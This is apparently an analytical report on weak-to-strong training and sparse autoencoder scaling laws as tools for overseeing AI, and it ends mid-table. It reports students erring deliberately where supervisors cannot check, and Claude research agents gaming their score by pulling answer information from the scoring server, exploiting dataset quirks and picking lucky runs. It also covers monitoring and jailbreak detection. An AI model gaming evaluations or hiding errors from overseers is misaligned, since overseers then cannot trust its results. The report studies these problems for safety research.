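A student model can beat its supervisor overall and still get worse in the cases the supervisor can't check. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by giving students two goals that can conflict. Small models such as GPT-2 learned to judge which of two chatbot responses was more harmless, and larger students, up to Mistral 7B in the main experiments, then learned from their labels. Some students learned from these labels alone. Others also received an explicit reward for harmful predictions, or also trained on examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

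The second goal made students fail some test questions they would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues define the deception score as the share of these new errors that fell on questions that a strong model trained on correct labels answered correctly with at least 75% confidence, while the weak supervisor did not. In the experiments with reward models, the score ranged from around 0.2 to above 0.5, and it rose as the gap in ability between student and supervisor widened.

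"Deception" suggests more than the experiment can show. The researchers built the conflict into the training, and a student with no information about which questions its supervisor can answer could produce the same pattern. For instance, the supervisor's labels are less certain on questions it can't answer, so a competing goal could override them more easily there. A stronger student can also answer more questions that its supervisor can't, so more of its errors could fall on those questions. Yang and colleagues checked this second explanation for one of their supervisors and found that the deception score grew faster than the number of those questions, so the explanation probably accounts for only part of the rise.

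Whatever the cause, a real overseer would miss these errors. In most cases the students still outperformed their supervisors at judging harmlessness. Training through a model of intermediate size reduced the deception score somewhat, but using only labels that were both correct and confident did not reduce it. That is discouraging because cleaner labels are the obvious thing to spend money on.

### Following one model through pretraining

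The original curves compare models of different sizes. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the student's size fixed and varied how much pretraining it had received. They used copies of two open models saved throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy on labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor and tested it on judging which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless.

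The earliest copies of the student, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not benefit from weak supervision. Accuracy then climbed past the supervisor's and levelled off, fluctuating for the rest of pretraining. So the technique needs a well-pretrained student, but past a certain point more pretraining of the same model added little. Measuring only the climb could have produced a steep and misleading trend line.

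The paper offers a mathematical reason for the levelling-off. In a simplified model of training, and leaving out a term that vanishes for very large models, the student's squared distance from the correct solution is at most

$$r\,D_0 + (1-r)\,D_\infty, \qquad D_\infty = \frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

where $D_0$ is the limit on the distance at the start and $r$ shrinks as training goes on, so the bound moves towards the floor $D_\infty$. The first part of the floor depends on the size of the training steps ($\delta$) and the noise in them ($G$). The second depends on $\phi$, the supervisor's systematic bias. Both are smaller when the pull towards the correct solution, $\mu$, is stronger. Taking smaller steps reduces the first part but does nothing about the second. The theory represents pretraining by a much simpler statistical procedure, so it explains the shape of the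 curve better than it predicts where a real model would stop improving.

Yao and colleagues also looked for a quick way to predict whether a student would benefit. Over the first 50 copies, the accuracy of a linear probe on the model's activations explained between 44% and 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy, compared with 26% to 45% for the model's loss. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on fixed activations. Because Yao and colleagues worked with models whose training data others had chosen, they couldn't separate the benefit of pretraining in general from that of pretraining leakage.

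If the supervisor's errors limit how far the strong model can improve, one response is to ask less of the supervisor. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a weak model comment on a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. The strong model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. Much of the first gain may have come from the second chance to answer rather than from the comments. With 16 attempts per question, where one success is enough, the instruction score was 77.8% without comments, 90.8% with ordinary comments, and 88.0% with comments selected for having turned right answers into wrong ones. When Jin and colleagues used the comments for training, they kept only those that led to a correct revised answer, so this method again needs tasks whose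 answers someone can check.

### Nine Claude agents and a PGR of 0.97

The highest PGR came from a search by AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. The weak supervisor was a chat model with half a billion parameters and the student was a base model with 4 billion, both from the open Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, the kind of task on which the original methods had done worst.

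Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days. Each had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked, receiving a PGR score each time. After 800 agent-hours, their best method had reached 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

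The comparison with the two researchers isn't quite even, because they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and test them against the final score without limit. The result is still remarkable for five days' work, and it is hard to attribute to one lucky method, since other ideas from the agents scored 0.93, 0.78, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62. The starting directions also mattered, as agents without them soon converged on a few similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

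The idea that scored 0.78 is the one the researchers later tried on a commercial model. It begins by asking the untrained strong model to choose between the two responses, using several wordings and both orders, and recording how strongly it prefers each response. A statistical model then estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, given how confident the supervisor was and whether the strong model agreed. Combining the weak labels with the strong model's preferences gives a probability that each label is correct, and the student trains on these probabilities. The procedure repeats twice, with the student's improved judgement replacing the untrained model's. Where the weak labels look unreliable, the method falls back on the strong model's existing judgements, so it can only work if those judgements are informative.

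### From chat data to maths, code and Claude Sonnet 4

To see whether the ideas depended on the chat data, Wen and colleagues took two of them to new tasks, which were judging whether solutions to maths problems and programming problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic gives the results in its announcement:

| Idea | PGR on maths | PGR on code |
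|---|---|---|
| Best on chat data (0.97) | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best on chat data | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The best idea transferred almost completely to maths and lost about half its PGR on code, where it still doubled the human baseline. The second idea relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code than on maths. An overseer could therefore check in advance whether the student has the ability a method relies on, which a PGR from one dataset does not show.

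The researchers then took the idea that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which responses people found more helpful. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The announcement calls this the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report identifies it as one of the top ideas, so the researchers apparently never ran this test on the method that reached 0.97.

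Wen and colleagues blame the first step of the procedure, in which they asked the base model to choose between two responses. Its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that their method failed to elicit relevant knowledge the model may have had. They used only its immediate choice between "A" and "B", without letting it reason first or trying other ways of scoring the responses.

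That explanation is plausible and easy to test, but it remains an untested hypothesis about one failed trial. The trial also can't show that weak-to-strong training fails on production models, because its half-point gain can't be converted to a PGR without the supervisor's score and the ceiling. It does show that a score of 0.78 on small models was a poor forecast of the benefit on a large one, at least with the same simple procedure, so a funder who had budgeted for the improvement would not have gotten it.

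### Raising the score without better supervision

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor. Some exploited regularities in the datasets that correlated with the right answers. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best by chance, extracted information about the answers from the scoring server, or ran code to see whether it worked instead of predicting whether it would. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

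Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified these entries and that they do not invalidate the results. The successful transfer to maths supports this somewhat, since a trick tied to the chat data would be unlikely to work there. But the ordinary safeguards did little to prevent such tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed them only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder test questions set aside as out of distribution, because those questions contained the same patterns.

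Picking the best of many runs can inflate a score even when everyone is honest. Suppose a method's PGR varies between random starting points with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 runs will score about 0.125 above the method's true average, and that difference will tend to disappear on a fresh test. Wen and colleagues point out that unlimited submissions had in effect turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods.

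### How a proxy can rise while its target falls

The best-known measurements of what happens when people optimise hard for an imperfect score come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They used one large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

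They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to raise the proxy's score. For both, they measured the amount of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's output has moved from the original's. The gold score, counted from its starting value, closely followed

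$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separately fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much the proxy helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly its flaws take over. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. In the other, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

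For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it's easy to work out what this means in practice. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$:

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |

The proxy's score keeps rising down the table, because choosing from more answers can only raise the top score. A plot of the proxy score alone would therefore show smooth progress. A plot of the gold score that stopped at 150 answers would also show only improvement, although the slowdown between the first two rows is a warning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the decline was fairly predictable for anyone who had gold scores to fit.

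Much the same thing can happen in weak-to-strong training. The student trains to match the weak labels, which are the proxy, and its true accuracy is the target. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall as the student learned its supervisor's mistakes.

The parallel with the Claude agents is looser. They were optimising PGR, which Wen and colleagues calculated from correct answers, so on the chat data it was closer to a gold score than to a proxy. It becomes a proxy only when people use it to predict results on other data or models. In that role, the drop from 0.97 to 0.47 on code and the failure on Sonnet 4 show that it was imperfect, but not that further searching made real performance worse. To find that out, the researchers would have to test methods from successive stages of the search on new tasks and look for a point after which later methods did worse. Results from two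 finished ideas can't reveal such a peak, and the maths result gives no sign of one. The 2022 formulas can't settle this either, because they measure optimisation by how far a language model's output has moved, and a search through research methods has no obvious equivalent.

### The August 2026 follow-up

Four months later, Anthropic published a larger test of automated researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes it in full. Claude agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between a model's results on public safety benchmarks and a perfect result. This score resembles PGR, but the top of the scale is a perfect result instead of the performance of a strong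 model trained on correct labels.

The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, typically three to five for each behaviour. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before it was run, and a separate check of about 1,600 transcripts found attempts to cheat in 39. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

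The methods transferred better than in April. The best ones also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search. Claude Sonnet 5 then searched for methods on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Within 60 hours and after more than 50 attempts, it found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

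This is only indirect evidence for weak-to-strong training, because the weaker model designed the training rather than supplying answers for the stronger one to learn from, and the benchmarks already had a way to score each attempt. The agent also developed its method on Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't test the step that had failed in April, transferring a method from a small model to a production one. Increasing the model size by a factor of 4.7 is a similar step, but a much smaller one.

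Anthropic acknowledges that the benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that much of alignment research is hard to supervise because it has no clear measure of success, and that automating it could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The experiments in April and August avoided most of that difficulty by using problems that could be scored.

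## Reading the fitted law for sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a language model represents, so researchers can't grade a sparse autoencoder's dictionary the way they grade chess moves or solutions to maths problems. Instead, they measure how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues published formulas for how the reconstruction error falls as autoencoders grow, and described them as clean scaling laws. The formulas fit well, but putting actual numbers into them gives a less encouraging impression than the plots do.

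### How an autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An activation $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers recorded at one point in the model while it processes one token. The autoencoder has $n$ latents, usually far more than $d$, but uses only $k$ of them for any one activation:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder subtracts an offset $b$ from $x$ and uses the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ to compute a score for each latent. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction, a list of $d$ numbers, for each latent. It multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's score, sums the results and adds $b$ back. Training adjusts $b$, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ to minimize the squared distance between $x$ and the rebuilt $\hat{x}$.

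A toy autoencoder takes activations of two numbers and has three latents, $k=1$ and no offset. The latents' directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions to compute its scores. For the activation (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. The autoencoder keeps only the third latent, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly. If that latent responds only to text about bridges, an overseer can read the activation as "bridge, strength 5". For the activation (3, 1), the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6, so the decoder returns (3, 0) and the squared error is 1.

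Gao and colleagues divide the autoencoder's error by the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average in the toy example is zero, that guess has a squared error of 10 on (3, 1), so the normalised error is 0.1. Over many activations, a normalised error of 0.1 means that the autoencoder misses a tenth of the variation.

Earlier autoencoders, including Anthropic's, had no fixed $k$. Their training penalized the sum of the latents' strengths, which discouraged using many latents but also shrank the strengths of those that should be active. TopK avoids this shrinkage and lets researchers compare errors while holding the number of active latents constant.

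### Error against compute

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design, using a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. For the lowest error at a given training budget, they fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the compute used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The fit gives these values:

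| Compute $C$ | Normalised error |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.237 |
| 0.0001 | 0.211 |
| 0.001 | 0.190 |
| 0.01 | 0.172 |
| 1 | 0.146 |

Raising $C$ tenfold from 0.00001 lowers the error only from about 0.24 to 0.21, and the next tenfold increase lowers it slightly less. An autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still leave almost 15% of the variation unexplained. Halving the error in the first row would take about 2,900 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. The published axis is labelled from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth, so the last rows extrapolate far beyond that range.

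Gao and colleagues had reservations about this curve, calling training to the best error per unit of compute "arguably unprincipled" because errors from dictionaries of different sizes are not comparable. A language model's loss matters directly because people use its predictions, whereas people use an autoencoder for its dictionary, and a larger dictionary makes reconstruction easier. Choosing which 32 latents are active out of 32,768 can convey about 360 bits of information, while choosing 32 out of 16 million can convey about 650. The larger autoencoder can therefore use more information to describe each activation, whether or not its latents mean anything.

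With infinitely many latents and $k=1$, an autoencoder could use a separate latent for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly, but it would be a lookup table with no structure to interpret. The end of the curve that looks best can therefore be useless in practice.

### Error against dictionary size and active latents

A second law describes autoencoders trained until they stop improving:

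$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The fitted law becomes an ordinary power law in $n$ with a floor once $k$ is fixed. At $k=32$ it is $1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$, and at $k=128$ it is $2.14\,n^{-0.221} + 0.177$.

| Latents $n$ | Error at $k=32$ | Error at $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
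| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At $k=32$, the fitted error never falls below about 0.20, however large the dictionary becomes. With a million latents, increasing the number active from 32 to 128 lowers the error as much as keeping 32 active and enlarging the dictionary to about 70 million. But an overseer then has four times as many latents to read for every token, so the gain in accuracy comes partly from giving up interpretability. The law also holds only while $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$.

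The two laws have different floors. For the plotted values of $k$, from 32 to 512, the joint law's floor is between 0.20 and 0.16, while the compute law's is 0.09. An autoencoder trained on a limited budget can't beat one trained to convergence, so if both fits describe the same activations, at least one floor is wrong. Both laws could still fit their own data well, as the laws with and without a floor did for language-model loss.

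Larger dictionaries also need more training tokens. On GPT-4, the number needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Training compute scales with the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens, so a dictionary ten times larger takes about 45 times as much compute to train. Gao and colleagues point out that the token trend must eventually break, because each latent would receive less and less training. They trained a 16-million-latent autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, but lacked the compute to reach convergence and left it out of the fitted series.

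For an investment in safety, the more worrying trend is that a dictionary of fixed size gives a higher error as the language model under study grows. Gao and colleagues found that with $k$ fixed, larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and that their error also falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

### What the floor may contain

Gao and colleagues initially expected no floor on the error of autoencoders, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. They added one because the fits were much worse without it. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error from the least structured ones falls so slowly that it looks constant. To test this, they trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions. Error scaled as dictionary size to the power of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for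 real activations of the same dimension from GPT-2 small. At the slower rate, making the dictionary ten times larger removes only about 9% of the error.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) splits the reconstruction error into two parts, mainly using openly released autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each autoencoder, the researchers fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. The part the map can predict is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, so the improvement came from the linear part.

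For one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues fitted a total error of $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$ and a constant nonlinear error of 0.122. At $n$ = 1 million latents, the total is 0.22. Of this, 0.034 would disappear as the dictionary grew, 0.064 is linear error that stays constant in the fit, and 0.122 is nonlinear error. If the trends continue, larger dictionaries would not remove about 85% of the total.

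This residue affects the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues put each part of the error into the running model, both parts harmed its predictions roughly in proportion to their size. They also trained new autoencoders on each part, and those trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable latents than those trained on the linear error. Larger autoencoders mostly struggled with the same tokens as smaller ones, so an overseer can't count on a bigger dictionary to capture what a smaller one misses. Using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers noticeably reduced the nonlinear error, which suggests that part of the floor comes from the technique rather than the activations.

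Another possible explanation is geometric. An autoencoder builds activations out of straight directions, but activations may lie on curved surfaces (manifolds), which a few flat pieces can only approximate. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 150 artificial surfaces with separately adjustable dimension and curvature. A surface's dimension mainly determined how quickly error fell with dictionary size, while its curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size. Autoencoders rebuilt the completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

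Zaher and colleagues also refitted the OpenAI law to 844 autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma models. The slope varied considerably with depth. It was low in the middle of the network and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, where it came within about 0.03 of OpenAI's value. Gao and colleagues had picked that depth because they wanted a layer rich in features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token. Their slope therefore came from one of the more favourable places to measure it. The comparison is rough, since most Gemma layers had only two dictionary sizes and training budgets differed between them, and Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at just six layers.

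### When more latents find few new features

Curved features could cause a different problem that would not show up in the error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) begins with the case researchers hope for, in which every feature is either present or absent. Each new latent then captures the most common feature still missing, so a lower error means the autoencoder has captured more concepts.

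If a common feature varies continuously, like a position on a circle, an autoencoder can represent it with a few latents or cover the circle with dozens, each responding to a short arc. Each extra latent lowers the error slightly. If the feature is common enough, adding these latents can reduce the error more than learning a rare concept would, and the autoencoder then uses most of its dictionary for fine distinctions within a feature it already represents.

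Whether this happens depends on two exponents. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a feature falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when $m$ latents represent it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, the total error still falls as a clean power law, but the number of features found grows only as

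$$D(n) \propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.05$, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents finds about 4.5 times as many features. In one simulation with a single continuous feature, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Those values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are plausible. Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents are active in Gemma autoencoders, and measured $\beta$ at about 0.05 when they trained autoencoders on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. But real features also vary in strength, and when the researchers added this variation, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. If thousands of latents covered one surface, many would point in almost the same direction, and the Gemma autoencoders have few such pairs. Michaud and colleagues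 leave the question open. The evidence so far leans against the worst case, but the error curve alone could not have ruled it out, because it follows a power law either way.

### Two scores for the same autoencoder

Reconstruction error counts every part of an activation equally, although some parts affect the model's behaviour more than others. A more direct test is to replace the activation with the autoencoder's copy as the language model runs and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The 16-million-latent autoencoder scored 98.2% on one common measure of this effect. GPT-4 did less well on another measure, where using the copy made it only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

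Both figures come from Gao and colleagues and describe the same result. The first uses a scale on which 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss when zeros replace the activation. Zeros raise the loss so much that almost any reasonable copy of the activation scores near 100%. If the normal loss is 2.0 and the loss with zeros is 12.0, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18, an increase of 9%. Under the 2020 scaling law, where loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of compute, undoing that increase takes about 5.6 times the compute. So in this invented example, a model at 98.2% has lost more than four-fifths of its effective training compute.

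Gao and colleagues put the 98.2% figure in a footnote and recommended the compute comparison. That comparison is more useful to an overseer trying to explain GPT-4's behaviour, because the behaviour the autoencoder fails to capture includes whatever separates GPT-4 from a much weaker model. The comparison doesn't show that the autoencoder captured 10% of GPT-4's concepts, or that it would miss any particular dangerous concept.

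### Dead features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found a similar trend on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. Their three autoencoders left at most 35% of the variation unexplained, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. But many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

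| Latents | Share dead | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many in use. Its loss was still lower, as the scaling law had predicted, so the waste did not show in the loss curve. This problem may be fixable. Gao and colleagues changed how they initialised the encoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents, and only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. That left about 15 million in use, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary, although that one had more latents in total.

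The dictionaries' incomplete coverage of concepts was harder to fix. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training data. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion live latents. If the training data must grow in proportion to the dictionary, as they suggest, finding concepts ten times rarer would take about 100 times as much compute. They thought finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, and that the field needed far more efficient methods. This matters for safety because the concept an overseer is looking for, such as one specific way of sabotaging code, may be rare.

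The researchers wrote that they lacked "a gold-standard method" of assessing a dictionary's quality. They used the training loss because dictionaries with a low loss tended to contain interpretable features. They had already tried a different penalty on active latents, which improved their proxy metrics but made the features less interpretable, for reasons they could not identify.

Direct experiments gave better evidence that the features were real. One feature was active on many kinds of programming error. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model reported an error in correct code, and when they forced it to a strongly negative value, the model ignored a real bug. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Some features related to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons, though Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much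 into this, since a model can represent lying without lying. A funder could have found these results persuasive even if the loss had followed no scaling law.

### Other measures of quality

Gao and colleagues did try to measure quality more directly, using three main tests besides downstream loss. In the first, they checked how well the single best latent could do each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a text is in French or whether a person is alive. In the second, they explained each latent as a simple set of text patterns and checked whether the patterns matched when the latent was active. In the third, they switched off one latent at a time and measured how concentrated the effects were among the model's next-word scores, on the theory that a natural feature should affect only a few words.

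| Metric | More latents in total | More latents active |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Better | Better |
| Downstream loss | Better | Better |
| Best single latent on known tasks | Better | Better, then worse |
| Match with text patterns | Better | Worse |
| Narrowness of effects | Better | Better, then worse |

The middle column is encouraging because all five metrics would be unlikely to improve together if larger dictionaries were only exploiting their looser bottleneck. The last column shows that error is still a poor guide when $k$ changes, since using more latents lowers the error but makes the latents harder to explain with text patterns. Near $k=512$ on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, the other quality metrics also got worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends reporting reconstruction, sparsity,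 the ability to tell concepts apart and downstream loss separately, which would make such conflicts visible.

Most of these tests used GPT-2 small, and each has weaknesses. The 61 tasks require researchers to know in advance which features to expect. Text patterns can capture only simple latents, and explanations can look better than they are. An earlier scoring method rated the explanation "stop" highly for a latent that was active only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", because it mostly checked whether the explanation covered the latent's activity and hardly penalised false alarms. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-2 on values reconstructed from their explanations alone, the best result beat a model that predicts each word from the previous one, but the explanations missed most of what the autoencoder had captured. They also reported that many activations of GPT-4 latents did not yet correspond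 to a single clear concept. None of the tests compared an autoencoder with a linear probe trained on the full activations, and safety value depends on that comparison.

### From smooth loss to useful performance

One of these links looks almost as clean as the original curve. With $k$ fixed and only the dictionary size changing, the relationship between reconstruction error and downstream loss followed a power law. Together, the two curves suggest that more compute lowers reconstruction error, which in turn lowers downstream loss. The further claim that a lower loss makes the autoencoder more useful has less support than either of those steps. The best evidence on how often such a step works comes from language models, where researchers have long tried to predict performance on specific tasks from pretraining loss.

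*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to extrapolate or showed no trend. These were mostly well-known tests, and the loss had fallen smoothly throughout.

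Small choices could also change the trend. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one collection of training text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, and worse when they measured it on computer code. They then compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and found clear differences on three. Performance on a commonsense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean law in the other, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On another test, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. That failure is easy to fix, and the researchers say better methods may overcome some of the others. The 39% describes one set of tasks under the practices of the time, not the chance that a given safety technique will work.

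Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in a later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments*. They trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, a size at which others had found scaling laws unreliable, and traced the unreliability to poor tuning. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, they saw no usable law. A law appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. They also draw on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. But they found that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss itself, and they recommend using small experiments to understand how a model behaves as it grows rather than to forecast an exact number.

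Their condition about training data has a close parallel in autoencoders. The power law between reconstruction error and downstream loss held when Gao and colleagues varied the dictionary size and kept $k$ fixed, but it failed when they changed $k$ in an already trained autoencoder. It also failed across layers. In the last two layers of GPT-2 small, reconstruction error fell while the damage to the model's predictions grew.

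## Comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks

Reconstruction error and downstream loss measure how much of a language model's activity a sparse autoencoder preserves. But a funder needs to know whether an autoencoder helps people do a useful task better. The direct test is to choose such a task, do it as well as possible with simple tools, and see whether using an autoencoder gives better results.

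Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had already invested heavily in autoencoders, ran this kind of test in 2025. They were unsure whether a model has one true list of concepts for a dictionary to match. But they reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious tasks, such as noticing that a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already let people do something new. So they looked for a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, that other people cared about and that had a measurable result. They also wanted autoencoders to seem likely to have an advantage at it, since failure on an unsuitable task would prove little.

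The researchers chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot. The simple tool for this is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples. A win for the probe on similar data would be unsurprising, so the researchers cared most about out-of-distribution data, where they expected autoencoders to do better. They reasoned that a detector limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a probe that can weigh every number in the activation.

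### Detecting harmful prompts

The harmful training prompts came from the HarmBench collection and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, wordings that get a chatbot to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave them 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmful-looking prompts harmless that did not occur in the training data. A detector that had only learned to recognise a particular jailbreak would fail on these.

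All the detectors used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For an activation $x$ with latents $z_1, z_2, \dots$, they computed one of these scores:

$$s_{\text{linear}} = w\cdot x + c, \qquad s_{\text{single}} = z_i, \qquad s_{k} = c + \sum_{i\in S} v_i z_i$$

The linear probe learns a weight for every number in the activation. The single-latent probe uses the latent that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the $k$-latent probe learns weights for a small set $S$ of $k$ latents. Smith and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

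| Detector | Familiar data | New prompts and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
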